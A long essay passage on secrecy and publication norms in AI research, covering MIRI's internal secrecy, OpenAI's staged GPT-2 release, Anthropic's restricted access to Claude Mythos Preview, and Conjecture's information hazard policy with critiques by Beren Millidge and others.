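Zack Davis, a LessWrong commenter, accepted that MIRI should keep a clever idea for building AI off the public internet, but thought that secrecy among its own researchers "seems nuts". He argued that people who understand the danger can stay ahead of those who don't only if they can talk to one another without asking an executive first.

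Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose a project rests on a mistake, and each person who knows the details has a 15% chance of noticing it. If twelve researchers know them, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − 0.15)^12 ≈ 86%.

If only three people know the idea instead of twelve, the chance that at least one spots a mistake in it falls from 86% to 39%. If each person has a 2% chance of leaking the idea in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 22% with twelve people and 6% with three. Both calculations use the formula behind the unilateralist's curse, which applies to critics as well as leakers. Colleagues who think alike will miss the same mistakes, so the 86% is too high. Even so, compartmentalization makes sense only if a leak would be considerably worse than years of work on a mistake.

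An executive go-between doesn't fully replace conversation between researchers. Twelve researchers form 66 pairs, and the executive would have to understand everyone's work well enough to see which pairs had something to tell each other. Anyone with doubts about a project would also be raising them with someone who helps run it.

Commenters familiar with security work found the rule unremarkable. Military and intelligence organizations give people only the information they need, and some projects are so secret that staff can't acknowledge they exist. One commenter explained that everyone has some small chance of slipping up, so limiting what each person knows limits the damage and isn't meant as an insult. An organization that divides its staff into the trustworthy and the untrustworthy will find it socially very hard to restrict anything. Davis thanked him and admitted he hadn't thought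 carefully about organizational design.

Taylor replied that MIRI's rule protected almost nothing, because it concealed only who had a secret project, and nobody could learn how to build AI from that. She said MIRI could have let people say "I'm working on something secret" and nothing more. She inferred that the real motive, perhaps a collective one, was to keep people isolated and under control. Her argument that the rule protected little is convincing, but her conclusion about the motive doesn't follow, since leaders in a hurry can easily make a clumsy rule with no such motive. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers preferred blanket silence because it was easier than remembering exactly what they could say. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory.

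The comparison with intelligence agencies also leaves out their outside oversight, such as the House committee that Inman cited in defence of the NSA. MIRI announced no equivalent. The agencies are not a good model for looking after staff either. A commenter who had done classified work believed that people could lose their clearance, and with it their careers, for reporting money or mental health problems, so the people with the worst problems had the most reason to hide them.

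Ordinary employers also restrict criticism. One employer said on the forum that it had offered some departing staff generous severance for agreeing not to disparage it, and that such agreements are common. The employer thought they had prevented unfair remarks in a few cases, but the discussion had made it wonder whether to change its practice. A reader called such agreements a major breach of trust, especially if they also forbid staff to mention them.

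Leaders learn about the problems a secrecy rule causes mainly from people who complain. If the people affected can't discuss the rule with colleagues, each may conclude that the problem is personal, as Taylor says she did when she wondered whether she was "especially crazy". Leaders then hear few complaints and reasonably suppose that the rule is working.

An organization can avoid much of this without releasing any research. It can publish its secrecy rules, as MIRI partly did in 2018, and let staff criticize them to anyone. It can also choose an outsider, preferably one whose salary it doesn't pay, to hear the full details of complaints that involve secret work.

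## From GPT-2 to the restricted models of 2026: withholding an AI system

MIRI and Leverage mostly withheld ideas, which outsiders could not test without knowing them. A company that withholds a finished AI system can at least describe what the system does, publish samples and let a few people try it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote passable prose. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who helped announce GPT-2, later helped found Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a far more capable system because it was so good at breaking into software.

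### The stages of GPT-2

A language model predicts the next word in a text and can write by repeatedly adding the word it predicts. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On subjects common in its training data, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

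*Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, describes the company's concern that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that other researchers could reproduce the model, but wanted to limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

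In May OpenAI settled on a staged release, in which it would publish successively larger versions of the model, with time between them to watch for misuse. Size was measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

| Date of release | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

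OpenAI originally reported the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Before releasing the full model publicly, it shared the model with researchers at four institutions, who studied how convincing its text was, how extremists might use it, what biases it had and whether software could detect its output.

### What the critics objected to

CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, described a divided reaction. Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was trying to create hype, and complained that they could not replicate or verify its work. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if this work was not especially risky. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* called OpenAI's decision the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for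 safety reasons. Axios had covered a similar decision by MIRI a few months earlier, so the claim holds only if MIRI does not count as a major group.

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, joked in a tweet that The Next Web reprinted that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The joke's serious point is that people could already write lies easily, so the risk from GPT-2 depended on how much easier it would make writing them, which OpenAI had not estimated.

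Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, was angrier. According to The Lowdown Blog (2019), which reposted an article from The Verge, she said the decision put academics "at a big disadvantage". Training such a model took expensive computers and a lot of data, so university researchers depended on rich laboratories to share their models.

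The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made the most detailed criticism. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but gave academics no access. The press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers had only a short list of general risks to examine. EFF also objected to OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor could fix the public's readiness to believe fake news, and OpenAI had set no release date, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

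EFF was right about the analogy, but its objection also weakens a common argument for openness. Some critics said that publication matters even more for dangerous research, because others can then look for defences. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) points out that the GPT-2 debate borrowed its ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. AI researchers can't assume that publishing a text generator does the same.

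OpenAI had defenders too. Two of its researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told a panel covered by VentureBeat that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

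The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding it, and used a standard measure to show how large the advance was. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is

exp( −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_*N*) / *N* ).

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. A model that always chooses among ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on a long passage, OpenAI reported a perplexity of 8.6 for GPT-2, compared with a previous record of 99. People score about 1 or 2. GPT-2 was therefore a real advance, but predicting words better does not by itself make a model dangerous.

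### Connor Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student, said he had replicated the full GPT-2. He had spent about 200 hours and several hundred euros on it, and Google had lent him the computers. In an essay dated 6 June he announced that he would release his copy on 1 July, and asked anyone who disagreed to talk him out of it before then.

Leahy talked for an hour with three OpenAI researchers, who explained their worries and treated him with respect, but he still meant to release the model. Then Buck Shlegeris of MIRI persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and that researchers would need to be used to waiting when a colleague raised a safety concern. Leahy announced on 13 June, in "The Hacker Learns to Trust", that he would not release the model.

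Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of restraint to people who can act alone. Leahy complied even though he still stood by most of his original arguments. He deferred to the organization that had made the model and to a norm he wanted to see established, not to a majority. He reported that many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps most, fully supported releasing the model, so a vote among them might have gone the other way.

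One forum reader suspected that attention from high-status people had changed his mind. The attention probably made him more willing to listen, but it doesn't explain why an hour with OpenAI left him unconvinced. The episode does suggest that a field that wants outsiders to cooperate should answer their messages.

The copy also turned out to be bad. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy admitted that he had made beginner's mistakes when testing it, such as mixing training data with test data. He measured it again with OpenAI's help and got a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, worse than the record before GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released. He kept it private anyway, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because releasing it would undermine his message. People had debated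 its release for a week as if it were dangerous, and they learned how weak it was only because Leahy had consulted somebody able to check.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and several organizations were holding back their own large models. But two master's students with no experience in language modelling built a replication and published it. In *OpenGPT-2* they argued that secrecy was pointless because so many people could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Leahy's restraint may have strengthened the norm, but it could not keep such a model out of circulation. He later led Conjecture, the company with the written secrecy policy.

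### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Researchers at Cornell, one of OpenAI's partners, found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. OpenAI later reported average credibility scores, out of 10, of 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the large one and 6.91 for the full one. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Staged release should work this way, with each release providing evidence about the next.

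The results on detection were less encouraging. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flagged articles would be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would be about 91%.

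When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such models themselves. OpenAI had released only the smaller versions before then, so its finding could not cover public misuse of the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had access to the full model, showed that extremists could retrain it on their own writings to produce propaganda.

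The nine-month delay probably prevented little harm and did little damage. OpenAI gave reasons, consulted outsiders and completed the release, which is more than MIRI did with its private research. Lawfare argued that sharing the model with trusted partners reduced one drawback of closed publication, that it usually favours large institutions over small ones. The sharing helped four institutions, but researchers elsewhere still had to wait.

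EFF had feared that other laboratories would take OpenAI's decision as permission to stop publishing. Companies did become more closed a few years later, but they had commercial reasons to do so, and GPT-2 may have had little to do with it.

### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had not built it for that purpose, but the skill came with its general ability to write code and carry out long tasks. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

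Eleven organizations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. According to Fortune (2026), the partners would share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

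The analogy that EFF rejected for GPT-2 fits this case much better. Vendors can fix software flaws, so a few months' head start can do lasting good. Anthropic wanted the head start because it expected competitors to catch up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it predicted that many of them would have comparable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

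By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, roughly 200 each. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part. The delay helps defenders only to the extent that they repair what the model finds before a rival model comes out, and a volunteer who maintains a small program may not manage 200 repairs in that time.

Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It set no date for general release, which it made conditional on safeguards that could block misuse without blocking defenders. It had not yet developed such safeguards and knew of no other company that had. On 6 October 2026 it opened three levels of access to its most capable models, including a successor called Mythos 5.1. Qualified security teams, including those with no ties to Anthropic,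 can now apply for access, but Anthropic still judges the applications.

A developer may not always make the final decision about access to its models. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Checking a claim about a model you can't use

Most people had to take Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview on trust, but the company made parts of it easier to check. It described some flaws that vendors had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash of a written description, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the text. Once the vendor has fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the description, and anyone can compute its hash and compare the two. If the company had altered the description in the meantime, the hashes would not match.

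Publishing a fingerprint of a secret document partly answers the complaint that nobody can bet against a secret idea, because it commits the owner to a definite claim on a known date, which others can judge later. An AI safety group could do the same with a withheld result to keep a record of who found it first, as Gregory Breit's committee did with submission dates. But a fingerprint only shows that a document existed. If the group never releases the document, outsiders can't tell whether it was any good.

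In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) checked Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found a fix dated 25 March in OpenBSD's public records and traced the surrounding code back 27 years. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had recently begun to receive many good AI-written reports of flaws. Those reports may not have come from Mythos Preview, but they made Anthropic's account more believable.

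The comparison with Anthropic's previous model is harder to check because Anthropic ran the test itself. The company tested whether each model could turn flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. The earlier model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If the results are right, the new model was much more dangerous.

Willison concluded that the caution was justified, though he added that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz". His support carries some weight because he had looked at the evidence and gained nothing from the restriction, which left him without access.

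### Structured access and the choice of testers

OpenAI eventually let anyone download GPT-2. Anthropic gave its partners structured access, which lets selected outsiders use or test a system without receiving a copy. The partners send requests to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or one of three cloud companies. The provider can then watch for misuse, add safeguards and cut off users, which it could not do if they had downloaded the model. The Middlebury researchers had shown how easily someone with a downloaded model could retrain it.

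Structured access removes much of the conflict between safety and scrutiny, since critics can test a model without being able to pass it on. But the company can see what they are testing, may limit how much they can do, and can withdraw their access. Critics also usually can't examine the inside of the model. Even so, they can scrutinize it far better than donors could scrutinize MIRI's private research.

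Anthropic chose the partners based on what they had to protect. It estimated that, for most of those that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose defenders, but the partners are looking for flaws in their own software rather than checking Anthropic's claims. They also receive a valuable tool that most of their competitors lack. Anthropic listed safety testers among the groups it wanted to add later.

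In its April announcement, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and said partners would share information with each other as far as they could. It did not say whether partners could publish unfavourable findings about the model without Anthropic's consent. OpenAI had also chosen its partners for GPT-2, but the Cornell researchers published their work in *Foreign Affairs*, and OpenAI itself reported the Middlebury finding that extremists could misuse the model.

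An outside evaluator who works inside a company can see internal tests and unreleased models that ordinary users can't, but she can also become another insider who can't repeat what she knows. To be a real check, she would need to publish her conclusions whether or not the company liked them, perhaps after a short delay so that the company could remove details that would help an attacker. It would also help if someone other than the company appointed and paid her. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing, and such a body could also choose the evaluators.

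### Hazard, commerce and reputation

A company can have several reasons for withholding an AI system. Restricting Mythos Preview kept a dangerous tool from criminals, but it also advertised the tool to some of the world's largest companies, which would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced once their free usage ran out. Anthropic gave up sales to everybody else, which suggests that its concern was sincere. But safety and self-interest largely favored the same decision, so the decision alone can't show which mattered more.

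Decisions about research papers can be more revealing, because a paper may embarrass a company without helping any attacker. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke to Transformer anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts before publication. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get through review. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

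This is anonymous testimony about one company, and OpenAI may give a different account. If it is accurate, such a review would do very little to stop the spread of dangerous information. A positive paper about a new capability could pass easily even if it helped a careless competitor, while a paper showing that a product harms its users would struggle to pass even though nobody could misuse it. The public could also hear much more about how powerful a model is, even frighteningly so, than about what is wrong with it.

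Some of the people most worried about AI have criticized this kind of secrecy. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising their concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They also wrote that whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mainly cover illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

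They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and not release confidential information unnecessarily. None of these requests would require a company to let anyone download its models.

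## Conjecture's written secrecy policy and the case against such policies

The AI company employees who signed the 2024 open letter objected to broad confidentiality agreements. Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, also asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, but in July 2022 it published the rules those agreements enforced. Its chief executive was Connor Leahy, who had shelved his copy of GPT-2 three years earlier.

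Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers findings that could bring forward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Examples include code, techniques or theories that let someone train neural networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its use of, or even its interest in, published techniques for this purpose, because its interest might draw attention to them. One valuable limit is that the policy explicitly excludes anything that would only embarrass the company.

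### Three levels and a coordinator

Conjecture's policy classifies each project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about a secret project. Members of a private project can discuss it with certain groups, such as another alignment organization, and anybody may know about a public one. Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who may know about it and which details its members have agreed to share more widely.

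Leahy was also the "appointed infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. He and each project's leader chose the project's level of secrecy together. The rules favoured secrecy, since anyone could ask him to make a new project secret and he had to justify a refusal.

Conjecture explained the lists of names with some arithmetic. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. At 99% each, the chance is still only about 74%.

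### An imagined result

Suppose a researcher called Maya is studying how a language model stores facts and notices that a small change might let a network learn the same material with a third less training. She should treat the idea as hazardous until she has checked, so she takes it to her project leader or to Leahy, and they start a secret project to test it. She moves her notes to a restricted folder. The team discusses the work in person where possible, because written messages leave traces.

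Under Conjecture's policy, if a colleague asks Maya what she is working on, she may say that she has a secret project, but nothing more. (Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have allowed this answer.) Conjecture would prefer her to talk about her other work, but if someone asks directly whether she is hiding something, she should admit it and explain why. If a stranger at a conference describes a similar idea, she can listen but can't tell him what she knows, even if they will never meet again. She can't tell her boyfriend either, because her teammates would then have to trust him too.

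Suppose Maya wants help from Tom, who knows more about training. She asks the project leader, and then everyone on the project can object. Leahy settles any objection, and he can keep Tom out even if everyone else wants him.

Three months later, the experiments show that the gain disappears in larger networks. Maya wants to publish this so that nobody else wastes time on the idea. All the project's members and Leahy must first agree to make the project private. All the members must then agree again to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. Because every member has a veto, one reluctant colleague can block publication, and this becomes more likely as the project grows.

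The outside reviewers are the best part of the procedure, but the four people Conjecture named as examples, including Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, were all alignment researchers. Someone from mainstream machine learning would be more likely to know that a trick was old or had already failed.

If Maya had deliberately told an outsider the secret, Conjecture would have dismissed her. Leahy would have decided whether she did it on purpose, though everyone who knew the secret could have seen how he decided. If Leahy had been under suspicion, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would have decided instead, perhaps with outside help. Conjecture promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them.

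### What publishing the rules achieved

Conjecture gave accountability as its first reason for publishing its secrecy policy, writing "shame on us if we break this principle" in reference to not leaking dangerous findings. It also hoped that organizations with similar rules could talk more freely, since each would know what the other was allowed to repeat. The main penalty for a leak between organizations was that the leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", which Conjecture thought was enough in such a small field.

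This makes Conjecture answerable for leaks but not for excessive secrecy. Outsiders might notice a leak and blame the company, but they can't notice a harmless result that it kept secret for years, so no one's reputation suffers for hiding too much. Permanent damage to a leaker's reputation is also a harsh punishment when most of the people who will shun the leaker can't examine the evidence.

Publishing the rules let outsiders criticize them. A reader from Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss Conjecture's whole strategy with, because nobody else would know all its secrets. The reader suggested that two people should know everything. He also expected outside reviewers to take months where Conjecture might expect days, and proposed that reviewers agree to answer within a month. Another reader pointed out that the policy mostly describes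 a process and, apart from its few examples of hazards, doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular idea is dangerous.

Conjecture was unusually frank about how secrecy might affect its staff. Many were young immigrants whose friends were mostly colleagues, and they spent much of their time together talking about work. The company considered giving people on secret projects a trusted friend who would know the outline but not the details, though it did not promise to. Two staff members volunteered as confidants. But Conjecture also wrote that it should by default avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets, which might discourage people from admitting that they struggled with it.

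Other organizations praised the policy, but Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that none had publicly committed to anything similar. As far as they knew, one had adopted such a policy privately, which protects its secrets but doesn't make it accountable to the public.

Conjecture later proposed to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, and withheld some of the details under its policy. Critics knew about the policy but complained in 2023 that they could not judge whether the plan was feasible without those details. They suggested that if the details really were dangerous, Conjecture could show them to a few trusted researchers.

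### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, who wrote *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), at first accepted the case for secrecy but turned against it after seeing it in practice. An alignment researcher who replied to the essay recalled that Millidge had worked at Conjecture. The essay doesn't mention Conjecture, so it is unclear how far the company's policy shaped his views. He based the essay on his own observations and didn't measure anything.

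His argument that secret ideas stay overvalued comes down to incentives. Let *s* be the standing someone gains by claiming to have a dangerous idea, *w* the chance that the idea is worthless, *q* the chance that others would then find out, and *L* the standing he would lose. The claim pays off if

*s* > *wqL*.

Suppose, using invented values, that *s* is 1, *L* is 4 and the idea is 90% likely to be worthless. If the idea is public and others would expose a worthless one 80% of the time, the expected loss is about 2.9, so he would do better to say nothing. If secrecy cuts the chance of exposure to 5%, the expected loss falls to 0.18 and he gains by making the claim. Such claims can multiply without anyone doing this calculation, because people who make them win respect and rarely have to retract them.

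Sincere researchers can also fool themselves. A researcher who thinks his idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching the literature or weeks on an experiment. He never learns that the idea was already known or didn't work, and concludes that dangerous ideas are easy to find. This would explain why so many of the supposedly hazardous ideas Millidge heard about were already in the literature.

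Even a thorough literature search can mislead, because failures are hard to publish. An apparent gap may be an idea that several doctoral students tried and abandoned. Millidge thinks capabilities research resembles an efficient market, in which so many people are looking for improvements that somebody has probably tested most of the simple ones.

One reader asked for examples of these ideas. Another, who admitted having no inside knowledge, repeated a rumor that people at Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and decided it was hazardous shortly before others published it. If this is true, it is a different kind of failure from the one Millidge describes, because the idea worked well but secrecy delayed its spread only briefly.

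### When Millidge would allow secrecy

Millidge would generally withhold a finding only if there is strong evidence for four things:

- It advances capabilities more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
- It has no use for safety.

These conditions provide a standard for deciding what is dangerous, which Conjecture's policy lacks, but they are too strict. A finding that greatly helped careless companies and slightly helped safety researchers would fail the last condition, so Millidge's rule would normally favour publishing it. Testing a technique at scale also means doing capabilities research, which many alignment researchers want to avoid.

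The researcher who recalled Millidge's job objected to the demand that a finding already work at scale. He compared present AI systems to aeroplanes, and a future kind of AI to a rocket nobody has built. An early piece of rocket technology might be a crucial step even if it improved no aeroplane. He would also ask whether capabilities researchers were likely to publish the same thing soon anyway. If so, an alignment researcher could wait and work on something else.

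Keeping an idea secret while testing it partly addresses both concerns. *Secret Innovation*, a formal model of research in government agencies, suggests that secrecy can help risky ideas at this stage. In an open agency, a manager won't approve a pilot study of a risky idea for fear of the political consequences. Under secrecy, the researcher can run the pilot and bring back evidence that the project is viable, though this demands more of the researcher personally. But secrecy helps in this model only because the researcher tests the idea, and Millidge complains that people in AI safety often have an idea and stop there.

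Millidge also thinks the norms rest on a mistaken view of science, in which a lone genius solves the problem. Albert Einstein was a patent clerk when he did some of his best work, and could not have done it if physicists had shared their theories only with professors at a few elite universities. Letting a small trusted group see everything is therefore not enough, because the people with the next important ideas may be outside it. One reader answered that alignment is more like a single engineering project, which a small team can complete. But that team would still need the right people, who are hard to identify in advance.

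### Status and power

Millidge warns that secrecy leads to groupthink when leaders cite reasons nobody else is allowed to hear, and that leaders can also abuse it deliberately. They can keep people apart so that nobody shares what they have seen and notices a pattern of bad behaviour. They can also accuse a whistleblower of spreading dangerous information and threaten to fire them.

Conjecture had anticipated some of these objections. Its rules applied to executives as well as junior staff, and the company wrote that access to a secret was "by no means a sign of social status" and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. But the chief executive knew every secret and decided who else could know it. A company can't make access unimportant just by saying so, especially when access shows whom the chief executive trusts.

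Conjecture could have tested Millidge's main claim on itself. It kept a list of its secret projects and reviewed the policy every quarter. After two years, it could have counted how many of those projects had produced a real advance, how many had failed, and how many had repeated published work, then released the totals without revealing any ideas. Other organizations that keep such lists could do the same, and the results would be much better evidence than people's recollections.

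### Do people trust secret information more?

Millidge assumes that calling an idea secret makes people think more highly of it. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested a similar assumption in the context of American foreign policy. In one of their three experiments, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

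In another experiment, 56 undergraduates read two real government papers about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department favoured intervening and the National Security Council opposed it. The researchers randomly told each student that one paper or the other had been secret. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, compared with 6.89 among those who thought it had always been public. Both groups read the same text, so the gap of about 1.1 points came from the label.

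The remaining experiment used a 1978 council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. In a passage Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, the researchers say they told some participants that the memo had been secret and then explained that the council had used it to make decisions. Travers and colleagues concluded from the three experiments that people infer quality from secrecy.

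Trusting secret information more may be reasonable in government intelligence, since agencies spend a lot of money collecting information that others want to hide. It is less reasonable when a researcher declares his own idea secret, because he can do so easily and may benefit from it.

These experiments also differ from Millidge's case in two ways. The students could read the secret papers, while people who hear about a dangerous AI idea often learn only that it exists. The students also rated documents, whereas Millidge's case concerns admiration for the person who has the idea.

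*This article explains the secrecy paradox, but don’t tell anyone!* (2026), a Swedish study, deals more directly with status. It examined a forum thread, active for more than 16 years, about a rumoured government bunker. A few core users controlled much of the discussion, and people raised their standing by hinting at knowledge they would not share. One wrote that he and some others knew the answer but would "never dream of posting it". Users often announced publicly that they had sent someone a private message, which the study interprets as a way of telling everyone else they were excluded. In the Swedish Defence University's *Secrets confer status online* (2026), David Bergman says that revealing everything destroys both the secret and the value of knowing it.

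This fits Millidge's account of why such claims never get settled. But the evidence comes from a single thread, on a topic that attracts people who like secrets, and only one researcher coded the posts. There was also no ordinary thread for comparison, which matters because a few users dominate many forums even when nobody is hiding anything.

Secrecy can also make people suspicious. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, found that people generally disliked secret negotiations. They were more tolerant when the talks involved sensitive information, and less tolerant when a government was trying to avoid criticism at home. The survey measured whether people found secrecy acceptable, not whether they thought secret information was good, so it doesn't replicate the 2014 experiments. But both findings could apply to an AI safety group, which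 might impress people with its hidden knowledge and still seem to be trying to avoid criticism.

### Deferring to someone else's fear

If a colleague tells you about an idea that he thinks is dangerous but you think is nonsense, Millidge's argument suggests that you should say so publicly, because these claims lack public refutation. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a LessWrong post, argues that you should keep quiet.

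The post starts from the observation that alignment researchers disagree widely about how AI might cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows who is right. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, something dangerous will eventually get out. If worried people instead confide only in those who already agree with them, they end up in echo chambers. Letting the worried person decide what may be repeated makes it safer for him to consult a sceptic.

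The post acknowledges that a rule like this could let someone forbid everyone else to mention an ordinary subject such as birds. The rule therefore exempts anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. The second part of this exemption is hard to apply, because hearing an idea may steer you towards the research that leads you to discover it. One reader suggested that if you would have found the idea on your own a week later, you should have to keep quiet for only a week.

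Another reader thought the rule would let Bob stop people from discussing Alice's research merely because he feared it. The post's author replied that this was not the intended meaning and admitted missing the ambiguity. The version clarified in this exchange, which is close to the ordinary duty to keep a confidence, requires you to keep quiet only if the person who told you the idea thinks it is dangerous, and only until you would have learned it without them.

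The narrower rule is reasonable, but it gives up public correction in return for private criticism. If the sceptic tells his colleague that the idea is worthless and the colleague disagrees, everyone else who has heard rumours of it will keep overrating it. The colleague should at least be willing to tell those people that a sceptic examined the idea and was not impressed.

### Publishing interpretability research

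Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network. It is hard to decide whether to keep this research secret, because understanding a system could help people control it or make it more powerful. In November 2022, Leahy and colleagues at Conjecture wrote that they had spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They thought the field had many short, unpublished experiments that people ought to share, and promised to publish faster, including work that might be "sometimes even stupid". They would still keep hazardous findings secret.

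Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, strongly agreed. He said academics hesitate to discuss partial results because a rival might publish first, but most of Conjecture's staff were not seeking academic careers. Ben Pace had advised the founders to publish so that he and others could evaluate their ideas. He was glad they had done so and found the company more competent than he had expected, a judgment outsiders could not have made about its secret projects.

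The opposing case came up again in 2023, when readers debated Millidge's essay. One argued that a brilliant interpretability insight would probably help somebody build a more powerful AI before anyone used it to control the existing ones, because far more people work on capabilities. On this view, faster alignment research isn't enough if capabilities research speeds up even more. The same reader conceded that anyone who found something very useful for alignment and nearly useless for capabilities should tell everybody.

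Another reader argued that secrecy is worthwhile if it delays capabilities by more months than it delays alignment. Capabilities researchers outnumber alignment researchers by perhaps 10 or 100 to one, so hiding an idea they would soon find anyway gains little, while secrecy procedures could slow the smaller field considerably. This argument also depends on whether the idea is any good, which is another reason to test ideas before making rules to keep them secret.

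Anthropic reportedly takes a position between these. According to a statement quoted on LessWrong, it treats no area of research, including interpretability, as automatically safe to publish. It decides case by case, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases. This policy accepts the worried side's claim that safety research can be dangerous, but also counts the benefits of publishing, which a rule of secrecy by default can easily neglect. The person who quoted the statement said that Anthropic's procedure did not seem as public as Conjecture's. In the quoted passage, Anthropic does not say who conducts the reviews or whether anyone outside the company takes part.

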